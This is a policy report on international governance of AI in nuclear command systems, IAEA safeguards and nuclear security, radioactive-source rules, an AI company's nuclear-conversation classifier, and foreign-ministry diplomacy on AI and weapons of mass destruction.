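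People also tend to trust such systems too much. The Future of Life Institute brief cites evidence that users of AI tools may stop questioning or overriding them, and RSIS points out that a model's advice can look more objective than a colleague's, especially under pressure. A person who approves a recommendation within minutes, without the time or data to test it, has little control over the decision, even with the formal power to veto it.

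AI could also give leaders more time to think. If software finishes an analysis in one minute that used to take an analyst ten, the leader has nine more minutes. But this works only if governments use those minutes to think. If both sides use the speed to act sooner, neither gains anything, and they may end up handing more decisions to the software to keep pace.

Diplomats usually call the safeguard a "human in the loop". The phrase leaves open whether the human is the president, a duty officer or an analyst, how much time that person needs, whether they must see data the AI has not processed, and what happens if they refuse to follow the AI's advice. Governments that all promise a human in the loop can therefore run very different systems.

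### The pledge of 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first of the main commitments in a working paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), dated 29 July 2022. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The paper also commits the three governments to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis, as Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) highlight in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). This second commitment does not mention AI, but it would be a reason not to use any system that rushes leaders.

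"Informing" is the most demanding word in the pledge because it extends human involvement beyond the launch order to the intelligence behind it. The pledge covers only "critical" actions, however, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical. The paper states national policy and creates no legal duty. The conference ended without adopting a final document that could have given the wording wider support.

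In February 2023 the United States put the same wording in the preliminary version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It had removed the nuclear sentence by the time it opened the declaration to other countries that November. According to Su and colleagues, American consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. It is also not binding, and it contains general principles on military AI, such as legal reviews of weapons and oversight by senior officials, but no promise about nuclear weapons.

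### The military AI summits

The sentence reappeared at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in The Hague in February 2023. The first summit produced a Call to Action on military AI in general, which covered dialogue between governments and companies and respect for international law.

South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in September 2024, together with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The summit's Blueprint for Action lists 20 actions and repeats the nuclear sentence from the 2022 pledge word for word. Sixty-three countries adopted the blueprint, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. Four of them have nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Israel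 attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

At the Seoul summit, Pakistan and dozens of countries without nuclear weapons also signed. Most of the 63 signatories have no nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by signing and were stating what they expect of other countries. Fewer governments endorsed the outcome of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

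### What Biden and Xi said

China had not made a comparable promise, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do so. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign an agreement, and each government published its own account of the meeting. Biden left office two months later. Su and colleagues write that the statement affirms China's position, but leave open how the two governments would develop the statement or put it into practice, especially under Donald Trump.

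The two presidents promised less than the three governments had in 2022. If an AI system filtered all the sensor data, nobody checked the result, and a president ordered a launch because of it, the Lima wording would allow this because a human made the decision. Such a launch would be much harder to reconcile with the 2022 pledge, because filtering the warning data was surely critical to informing the decision.

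### The General Assembly resolution

In October 2025 Mexico introduced a draft resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear weapons systems. It did so in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored the draft from the start, and Bolivia and Brazil joined later (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Klare describes the draft as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks (*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

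The debate had already moved towards Mexico's position. Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament, reported in its *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command. Mozambique told the committee that most existing safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare".

The final text is resolution 80/23, published as UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it the Assembly does four main things:

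- It demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and explaining how they put this into practice.
- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in disarmament forums and treaty meetings.
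- It puts the subject on its agenda again for 2026.

"Demands" is a strong word for a legal recommendation. The paragraph on national policies is softer, asking states to report on them voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", which lets a government withhold almost anything about its nuclear systems. UN documents also often use "nuclear-weapon states" to mean the five that the NPT recognises, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could claim that this request does not apply to them.

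The resolution goes further than earlier texts by calling for human control of entire nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use the weapons. The preamble lists some of the risks of AI, including invented outputs, intrusion by outsiders and less time to react. The preamble also notes the statement by Biden and Xi, and quotes most of the 2022 pledge as the policy of France and the United Kingdom, without mentioning that the United States helped to write the pledge.

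### Why the nuclear-armed states did not support it

The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi and six nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Divided votes were normal that year. According to the United Nations, the committee took recorded votes on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted.

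| State | Commitment to human control | Vote on 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 pledge, Seoul blueprint, Biden-Xi statement | Against |
| United Kingdom | 2022 pledge, Seoul blueprint | Against |
| France | 2022 pledge, Seoul blueprint | Against |
| China | Biden-Xi statement | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Seoul blueprint | Abstained |
| India | National statement of October 2026 | Abstained |
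| Russia | None of these | Against |
| Israel | None of these | Against |
| North Korea | None of these | Against |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States therefore voted against a demand that overlaps heavily with their own pledge. According to RSIS, they argued that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to NC3. The preamble mentions benefits only for verifying disarmament and reducing risk, not for running nuclear forces. Their complaint has some merit, because better sensors could expose a false alarm before anyone acts on it, but a government could keep humans in control and still buy better sensors.

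Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. There is a case for starting with the people who know the systems, but those states had made little use of their opportunity to discuss it. According to the Future of Life Institute brief, the five governments have sponsored a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks since 2009, but it did not cover AI.

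China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan objected partly because the text was too narrow, since AI can also raise nuclear risks from outside NC3. It also said the text ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

The United States had a broader objection to UN rules on AI. In the same session it opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The committee approved the resolution by 166 votes to 5. Klare reports that American diplomats warned against "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A better-worded resolution on nuclear command would probably not have won American support.

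### What happened in 2026

The Assembly had asked treaty meetings to take up the question, and the NPT's members met in New York in April for their review conference. RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026) describes the opening. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty had to evolve to survive in the age of AI, and that humanity must never give up control over nuclear weapons as long as they exist. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, reminded them that the two previous conferences had failed to reach consensus.

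This one failed too, ending in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so the treaty's members still have no agreed text on AI in nuclear command. A dispute over another subject could have caused the failure, so it is not evidence that AI was too contentious.

The First Committee returned to the subject in October because the 2025 resolution had put it on the agenda. On 19 October India told the committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This public commitment was notable because India had not joined the Seoul blueprint and had abstained on the resolution. India's statement, like the one by Biden and Xi, covers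 only the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Mexico kept up its campaign in early November, when its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said the country was promoting an international initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). The initiative would also cover chemical and biological weapons, though their use is already banned whether a person or an AI decides on it. It is unclear whether the committee voted on a new text about nuclear command in 2026.

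Two related sets of talks moved slowly. The general resolution on military AI set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva, and UNODA was to give the First Committee a factual summary. The other talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. A conference in November 2026 ended with a promise of more discussion within two years, although about 100 countries wanted regulation. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). If these governments will not accept binding rules for autonomous weapons, they are unlikely to accept them soon for the systems that control their nuclear weapons.

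At a UN conference on 4 December, the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks. The treaty has 75 parties, and another 72 countries attended as signatories or observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report.

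### Whether a promise of human control is worth having

Supporters of these declarations point out that a leader who does not intend to hand the launch decision to AI loses no military capability by saying so. That is why rivals such as China and the United States could agree on it even when their relations were bad. Once a government has published such a policy, its own officers and engineers can refer to it when a contractor offers a more automated system, and other governments can ask what it means in practice. RSIS values the 2025 resolution mainly as a starting point for regular talks on subjects that the nuclear-armed states have been reluctant to discuss.

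Critics reply that nobody can tell whether a government keeps the promise. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but they cannot see from outside whether a person or a program assessed a warning. Even if a government opened its command centre to visitors, it could show them one version of the software and install another after they left. No government is likely to allow such visits, because an enemy who knew how the system worked would know how to deceive or disable it. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, likewise describes the resolution as a cautious move, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

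The other weakness of these pledges is that AI can make nuclear war more likely without playing any part in the decision to launch. Militaries could use it to find an enemy's mobile missile launchers and guide conventional weapons to them. A government that expects to lose its missiles this way has a reason to fire them early in a crisis. The Future of Life Institute brief describes this as mainly a problem for China, which relies on mobile land-based launchers, while the other four recognised nuclear powers depend more on submarines. All of this could happen with humans making every decision and without any state breaking its pledges.

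States have some reason to keep these pledges even without verification. They make them partly to steer their own institutions, and a government that fears an accidental war has a selfish reason to keep its word. This reasoning holds for the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which states have little reason to automate. It is weaker for early warning and intelligence, where AI offers real advantages and each side may fear that the other will adopt it first. The existing pledges are therefore most credible for launch decisions, where states are least likely to want automation anyway.

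### Proposals for going further

In a study funded by the German foreign ministry, Su and colleagues want governments to move beyond the phrase "human in the loop". They propose talks on exactly how much human control is needed, and red lines for how far and in what form AI may be integrated into nuclear systems. A red line might forbid software that combines satellite and radar readings into a single score without showing the separate readings.

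They also suggest borrowing from the principles that states have discussed for military AI, such as training operators to understand a system's limits and making named people responsible for it. These measures would have to cover contractors too, because companies that supply parts of a nuclear system may use AI in their products. Most of the principles also require AI to comply with the laws of war. That requirement helps little with nuclear weapons, because the International Committee of the Red Cross considers it extremely doubtful that anyone could ever use them lawfully.

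The proposals from the Normandy talks are more technical. In the Future of Life Institute's published framework, AI would only support decisions, and there would always be another source to check its warnings against. The launch command would have no electronic connection to the early-warning and decision-support systems, so a faulty or hacked program could not pass an order to the missiles. Governments would regularly audit their own systems and run backup programs trained on different data, since programs trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

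The five governments would also promise not to attack each other's command systems with AI, for example by corrupting their data, and to avoid systems that could start a pre-emptive strike on the basis of a prediction. They would set up a channel for quick contact if an AI system malfunctioned, and senior military officers would meet every two years. Eventually a new intergovernmental agency could recommend standards and tests. The paper predicts resistance to the agency and suggests that it could begin with joint training.

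They would start with a short joint declaration by the five leaders that humans remain responsible for nuclear decisions, including the support and communication systems behind them. They consider this achievable because, in their view, all five have already said something similar alone or in small groups. The declaration could follow on from the leaders' January 2022 joint statement on avoiding nuclear war, perhaps with the Security Council's backing. Su and colleagues are less optimistic, and report that American appeals to Russia and China for such commitments had made limited progress.

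The pledge not to attack command systems would be as hard to verify as the existing ones, and a government preparing for war would have strong reasons to break it. The domestic safeguards are more promising because they don't require rivals to trust each other. A state that keeps a second source of warning data, or separates its launch command from its analysis software, is safer even if no other state does the same.

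## What is done about AI and nuclear or radioactive material?

The IAEA deals with the material someone would need to build a weapon, whereas pledges of human control concern weapons that already exist. The agency's powers depend on whether it is carrying out safeguards or helping with nuclear security.

The IAEA's safeguards inspections bind the states that accept them, but its guidance on nuclear security, the protection of material and plants from thieves, saboteurs and hackers, is voluntary. The agency also sends experts or equipment when a government asks. *Nuclear Security* (2024), a resolution of the IAEA's annual General Conference, says that responsibility for security within a state "rests entirely with that State". The agency can therefore adopt AI for its own inspections, but it can only advise governments on the danger AI poses to their plants.

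### Reviewing surveillance images

In 2021 the IAEA had more than 1,300 cameras at nuclear sites to record what happens between inspections. At some plants an inspector needs several working days to review one month of video, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. That paper describes a program, built with two American national laboratories, that finds and outlines the heavy casks used for spent reactor fuel, which matters because it contains plutonium. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) presents a later system from the agency's own staff that follows the fuel's movements.

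Suppose a plant declares that it moved two casks into storage in March. The software marks the periods in the month's images when a cask appears, and the inspector checks those periods against the declaration. If there seems to be a third cask, the inspector has to find out whether the software misidentified another object, the operator forgot to report a movement, or someone removed fuel. The inspector may need to ask the operator or visit the plant to measure the fuel.

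Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, which works alongside the IAEA, is introducing an AI tool across the EU to help inspectors review footage. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the EU's Joint Research Centre, reports that the tool cut the events an inspector had to review over six months from 700 to 11, or by 98%. Inspectors train the tool themselves on a limited number of images and then test it at length. Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues, who include IAEA staff, explain that no ready-made models existed for this kind of footage.

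The 98% figure measures how much review work the tool saves. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but does not report how many events it missed or how many real movements the tests included. A missed event is more dangerous than a false alarm, because an inspector who checks 11 events will not see a removal hidden among the other 689. For this reason, participants at an IAEA technical meeting on AI wanted developers to penalise missed events, which makes the software flag more doubtful cases. Inspectors could also check a random sample of the discarded events.

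Nuclear safeguards have two advantages over a search for secret biological weapons sites. Fuel movements are routine, so developers can test their software on real examples, and inspectors have a legal right to visit to investigate an unexplained alarm. But developers have far fewer examples of actual theft or diversion, and a state removing fuel would try to disguise it.

### Open sources and the limits of software

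The agency also uses AI to find and rank public information, such as articles that might point to undeclared nuclear work. In January 2025 its safeguards department invited 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss what else the technology could do. The IAEA's summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, suggests using AI to search large collections of documents, analyse satellite images and detect when a surveillance camera is about to fail.

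Participants considered invented answers an unavoidable feature of current language models, and often preferred small programs built for one task, which are easier to check. They also suggested using systems that show the source document for each answer. The agency would need its own tests for satellite images, because a model that does well on ordinary pictures may do badly on nuclear sites. The summary concludes that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". A safeguards conclusion is the agency's formal judgement on whether a state has kept its nuclear material in peaceful use. A government accused on the basis of a program's output would reasonably ask how the program reached that output, and for many systems nobody could fully explain it.

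Other monitoring bodies use similar methods. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, for example, uses a program called NET-VISA to help it recognise nuclear tests, according to GovConExec's *Disarmament Organizations List Benefits, Concerns Over Access to AI, Other Emerging Technologies*.

None of these tools helps much if inspectors cannot get in. AI can compare satellite images of a building, for example, but it cannot measure the uranium inside. In June 2026, the agency's Director General told the Board that it had stopped all field verification in Iran that February (IAEA, 2026). *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* (NTV, 2026) reports that by September the agency had carried out only one inspection there in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant. The agency had also lost track of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to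 60%, which is close to weapon grade.

Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, sees safeguards as a good starting point for NPT members to discuss AI. Their discussions so far have been vague, and raising AI in nuclear command is likely to meet resistance. Software for reviewing video is a less sensitive subject, but governments disagree about safeguards too, as the Iranian case shows.

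### What the agency says about AI as a risk

The experts in Vienna warned that someone might use AI in making nuclear material, including in enrichment and reprocessing, the two steps that can produce material for a weapon. They said policymakers and industry would need to cooperate to prevent this, but proposed no rule. The safeguards department is responsible for keeping up with developments that could weaken its inspections.

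Bajema and Zarka, who surveyed and interviewed specialists for a year, also expect AI to change weapons programmes gradually over the next five to ten years. They title their chapter on nuclear weapons "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". If they are right, AI will mostly help states that already have the means to build a weapon. Safeguards cover these states best, provided the states let inspectors in.

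Hacking is a more immediate problem for nuclear plants. Fuming Jiang, an agency official, told NDTV that hackers have already broken into some. AI may help hackers, and any AI system that operators install also gives attackers a new target. For example, if an intruder altered the data used by a program that monitors a pump for wear, the operator might miss a fault or shut the plant down unnecessarily.

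The IAEA has responded with research and training. According to its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), the agency approved a research project in 2025 on the computer security of AI in nuclear technology. It is also writing a technical document on the safety and security of AI in power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. In the year to June 2025 it held 14 courses and workshops on computer security in general. Its May 2026 conference on computer security included a panel on regulating AI, organised by the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna.

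The agency may later issue more authoritative advice on AI. It is revising the four documents at the top of its security guidance, and 74 participants from 49 countries attended a 2025 meeting of the committee that oversees the work, according to the *Chair's report* (2025) from the WNTI, a nuclear transport association. National regulators often base their own rules on this guidance, so a passage on AI could have real influence even though it would not be binding.

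The IAEA's most prominent AI event, the *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy*, held in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, had a different purpose. The event page lists its main aims as powering data centres with nuclear energy and using AI to make the nuclear industry more efficient. People from 252 organisations registered. Nuclear Engineering International counted 23 nuclear operators, 25 suppliers, 29 regulators and 13 AI and technology companies among them, but only eight non-governmental organisations. Companies such as Google came because they need electricity. The meeting incidentally gave the agency contacts in firms whose models might one day receive questions about weapons.

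Member states have asked for little more. In the 2024 resolution, the General Conference noted the "potential benefits and challenges" of AI and told the Secretariat to keep identifying them, look into offering technical help, and report on progress. The conference adopted another resolution on nuclear security in September 2025, according to an IAEA (2025) list. Russia's mission in Vienna said that in September 2026 the conference adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, which normally include the one on nuclear security (quoted in RIA Novosti, *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). If that is correct, members gave the agency no new instructions on AI through that resolution in 2026.

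### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer, and companies use them to check welds and sterilise equipment. Most of the rules for protecting these sources are voluntary.

| Rule | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, amended in 2005 | Binds its parties | Uranium, plutonium and civilian nuclear plants, but not ordinary hospital or industrial sources |
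| Nuclear terrorism convention (2005) | Binds its parties | Criminal law on using radioactive material to cause harm |
| Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources | Voluntary; 153 states support it | National laws, licences and protection for dangerous sources |
| Guidance on imports and exports | Voluntary; 140 states | Checks before a source crosses a border |
| Guidance on disused sources | Voluntary; 75 states | Storage, return and disposal |

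The agency's figures for June 2025 show the least support for the guidance on disused radioactive sources. These sources may need guidance most, because a hospital that buys a new machine no longer has a reason to look after the old source, and disposal can be expensive.

In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open without knowing what it was. Four people died. The scavengers had no expertise, and better information would probably have stopped them. Getting hold of a source is the main obstacle for a deliberate attacker too.

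States reported 4,626 incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material between 1993 and 2025 (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Says About 55% Of Nuclear And Radioactive Material Thefts Since 1993*). Reporting is voluntary, so the true number may be higher. Environment Africa Magazine (2026) puts the number of thefts and attempted thefts at 730. About 55% of these happened during authorised transport, and the share rose to nearly 70% in the past decade. Locked vehicles, tracking devices and second drivers would do more to prevent these thefts than any filter on an AI system.

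AI could still help a thief, for instance by making a forged import licence more convincing. Under the export guidance, an exporter's regulator can already ask its counterpart in the buyer's country whether the licence is real. By June 2025, 153 states had named an official to answer such questions.

The agency's practical help also concerns custody. In the year to June 2025, it worked on physical protection at 30 facilities in 12 states, helped remove nine disused radioactive sources from one state, and was still working to remove 12 more from six other states. It also helps Ghana and Malaysia bury old sources in deep boreholes.

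Diplomats working on AI pay less attention to radiological weapons than to chemical, biological or nuclear ones. There is no treaty on radiological weapons, so no regular conference can put AI on its agenda, and the officials who know the subject mostly work for national regulators. A radiological attack would also usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon or a contagious virus. Bajema and Zarka's study of AI and weapons of mass destruction has chapters on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but none on radiological ones. Giving radiological weapons less attention is reasonable for people who work on AI, because AI changes the risk so little. But as a result, a new promise about "CBRN risks" from AI may do almost nothing to reduce radiological risks.

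### Keeping weapons knowledge out of chatbots

Governments keep much of what they know about nuclear weapons secret, so an AI company cannot easily tell which answers would be dangerous. In April 2024 the American company Anthropic therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. On 21 August 2025 the two announced a classifier, a program that sorts users' conversations into worrying and harmless ones (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

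NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Anthropic's models. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separates questions about weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. They left out secrets that the company was not allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. Because the company could not show users' private conversations to the government, it tested the classifier on invented ones, and the NNSA checked the results.

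The company reported that in that test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2% of the harmful prompts produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If the final test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

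Even a 1% false-alarm rate would matter in real use, because harmful conversations are rare. Among 100,000 harmless conversations and 10 harmful ones, such a classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on part of its traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

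Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Adoption is voluntary, and the classifier does not cover open-weight models. The approach also relies on an American weapons agency that is unlikely to help Chinese developers, who would have little trust in it.

No international body appears to have an equivalent. The IAEA would be the obvious candidate, but nuclear-weapon states could not simply give it a list of their most sensitive knowledge, because its staff come from many countries and the NPT forbids those states to help others build a bomb. The agency could more easily help with harmless questions. It has trained engineers, doctors and regulators all over the world, so it could write test questions, in several languages, that legitimate users ask. Any developer could use them to measure how often its filter wrongly blocks such users.

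## What do foreign ministries do about AI and these weapons?

A foreign ministry can bring experts and officials together, pay for research, make proposals to other governments, negotiate the wording of agreements, and help decide what companies and universities may export. It has no inspectors and runs no AI models. Germany's Federal Foreign Office has used most of these tools, and in June 2024 it held one of the few government conferences on what AI means for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together.

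### What a ministry can do

Few diplomats are scientists, so ministries often pay others to follow technology. The German foreign ministry agreed to fund CNTR, a research cluster on science and arms control, from January 2023 to December 2026, though it does not have to follow the cluster's advice. PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, shares the project with universities in Darmstadt and Giessen. PRIF's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Mean for Arms Control?* introduces a team that includes a biosecurity specialist, a computer scientist and a mechanical engineer. One of their subjects is whether machine learning can help tell an earthquake from a nuclear test. The cluster made AI the main topic of its 2025 review, according to *CNTR Monitor 2025*, a page by PEASEC, one of the research groups involved.

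A ministry can also propose an idea for other states to take up. The German Federal Government's annual arms control report, *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (2026), traces the planned science body for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) to a German proposal of 2019. Russia had already proposed a scientific advisory committee three years earlier. The German government wants the body to assess AI along with biotechnology and nanotechnology, but states have still not created it seven years after the German proposal.

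Diplomats spend more of their time negotiating texts, as in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) talks. European Union members usually agree on a common position before they speak. When the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) discussed AI in July 2024, Hungary spoke for the whole Union, and Germany supported that statement before adding its own.

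Export controls require a licence to send sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. They work poorly for AI because software crosses borders easily, as the European Leadership Network warned in its commentary for the Berlin conference. In 2023, the German foreign ministry founded the Erlangen Initiative with the UN disarmament office and Germany's export licensing agency to improve cooperation between research institutions and licensing authorities. The ministry also finances the initiative. Its second conference, in Nuremberg in November 2024, had almost 100 participants from 32 states and several international organisations, according to the German Federal Government's *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2024* (2025). A university that knows the rules is more likely to ask before sharing a sensitive design with a partner abroad, but the initiative does not decide which AI tools should need a licence.

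### The Berlin conference

The conference on 28 June 2024 was the third in a series called "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control", which the German Federal Foreign Office started in 2019. Its announcement of the second conference, *Rethinking arms control* (2020), was mostly about new weapons such as drone swarms and hypersonic missiles. The 2024 conference was about older weapons that AI might make easier to build or more likely to be used.

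The official attendance figures differ. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024) gives 190 experts, Germany (2024) told the OPCW "up to 160", and the government's annual report later gave 180 people from about 30 countries. Participants came from governments, international organisations, research institutes, companies and the press. Around 1,200 more people watched the opening speeches online.

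Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, gave the keynote. He said that AI was "a high risk" and that nobody could completely neutralise the danger, according to The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. He also thought AI could make existing weapons more precise and lethal, and so help erode already weak disarmament agreements.

The National also quoted Günter Sautter, the German government's commissioner for disarmament and arms control, as warning that germs created with AI could seriously challenge the ban on biological weapons. He called AI and cybersecurity a "key question" for states with nuclear command systems. He suggested that the world might have to redraw the line between scientific freedom and scientists' responsibility, and that governments should examine how to adapt export controls. He raised these as questions for later work and did not propose a rule.

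The speakers on the chemical weapons panel were Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory; Gisbert Schneider, who designs drugs with computers at ETH Zurich; and Stefan Mogl of the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland. They agreed that AI is not a weapon in itself and that its effect depends on how people intend to use it. They thought that governments might see a strategic advantage in using AI to develop chemical weapons, but that armed groups still faced high costs and dangers.

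If armed groups are the main worry, governments should ask AI companies to check their customers. If states have more to gain, these checks will help less, because a state can train its own model. The OPCW's inspections and states' readiness to challenge one another then become more important. But the panellists spoke in mid-2024, and their judgement about armed groups applied only "at this stage".

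Anja Dahlmann, head of the Berlin office of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, moderated the nuclear discussion. According to IFSH, she said in her summary that AI can support military decisions and help verify disarmament, but can also speed up warfare and make it harder for people to correct errors. She saw political declarations on military AI as the beginnings of regulation and said they needed more work.

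The German accounts contain less about the biological discussion. On its conference page, the foreign ministry warns that AI could "dangerously lower the technological threshold" for biological and chemical weapons, especially in combination with synthetic biology, which involves designing and building new genetic material. The ministry gives no evidence for this there, and the laboratory trial with beginners was still a year away.

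The European Leadership Network commentary proposed more specific steps for governments. It recommended that nuclear-weapon states review whether they could keep control of their weapons at all times, even with AI in the system. It called for all states to be as open as possible about experiments with AI in biodefence, because other governments could easily mistake this work for a weapons programme. It described an understanding between China and the United States on military AI as the most important step.

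### What came out of Berlin

None of the German government's accounts mentions an agreed declaration. Germany called the conference "a first step" and promised to follow it with money and technical expertise for the OPCW's conference in Rabat that October. On 12 July it signed an agreement to give 65,000 euros, according to OPCW (2024). Germany's ambassador, Thomas Schieb, said the Rabat meeting would build on the discussions in Berlin.

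The 65,000 euros can hardly be counted as a result of the discussions. On the day of the Berlin conference, The National already listed Germany among the countries that would pay for Rabat, along with China, Qatar, South Korea and Spain. The sum was also small compared with the almost 600,000 euros that the German government spent in 2024 on an international dialogue about missiles.

The OPCW's working group on AI is a more important possible result of the Berlin conference. Arias announced it only weeks after speaking there, and the conference may have helped him win support among governments, but the idea came from his own advisory board.

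A fourth conference in the series does not appear to have taken place by December 2026. In May 2025 the ministry hosted a workshop on verifying compliance with the BWC, with officials, laboratories, universities and biotechnology companies. It was smaller than the Berlin conference but more closely tied to a negotiation, because Germany was arguing in Geneva for a working group on verification tools. By August 2026 delegates there had agreed on most of what such a group would discuss, though it is not known how much the workshop contributed.

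In a separate event in March 2026, NATO held its 20th annual conference on weapons of mass destruction at the ministry, bringing together senior officials and experts from the alliance and its partners (NATO, 2026). In *Eröffnungsrede von Staatssekretär Dr. Géza Andreas von Geyr*, von Geyr (2026), a state secretary at the ministry, told them that the era of treaty-based arms control was "more or less over, for now". He put deterrence and defence first. He also wanted governments to look at how new technologies could help with verification where no binding treaty exists, though he did not mention AI by name.

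### How other ministries compare

| Foreign ministry | Main approach | Example | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Conferences, research funding, proposals | Berlin conference; 2019 proposal for a BWC science body | Money for Rabat; science body still under negotiation |
| United States | Proposals by senior officials; voting against UN texts | AI verification of the BWC | No detailed plan apparent |
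| United Kingdom | Joint papers and statements | 2022 nuclear pledge with France and the United States | A non-binding text that other states later repeated |
| China | Position papers, hosting experts, codes of conduct | Shanghai meeting of the OPCW's AI group; Tianjin guidelines | Contribution to the OPCW report; dispute over the guidelines |
| India | Conference and proposals on national measures | New Delhi, December 2025 | A proposed framework |
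| Morocco | Hosting with the OPCW | Rabat, October 2024 | Discussion, but no new duties for states |
| Switzerland | Regular support for expert meetings | Spiez CONVERGENCE | The drug-discovery experiment |
| Mexico | UN resolution | AI in nuclear command | An adopted text and a place on the 2026 agenda |

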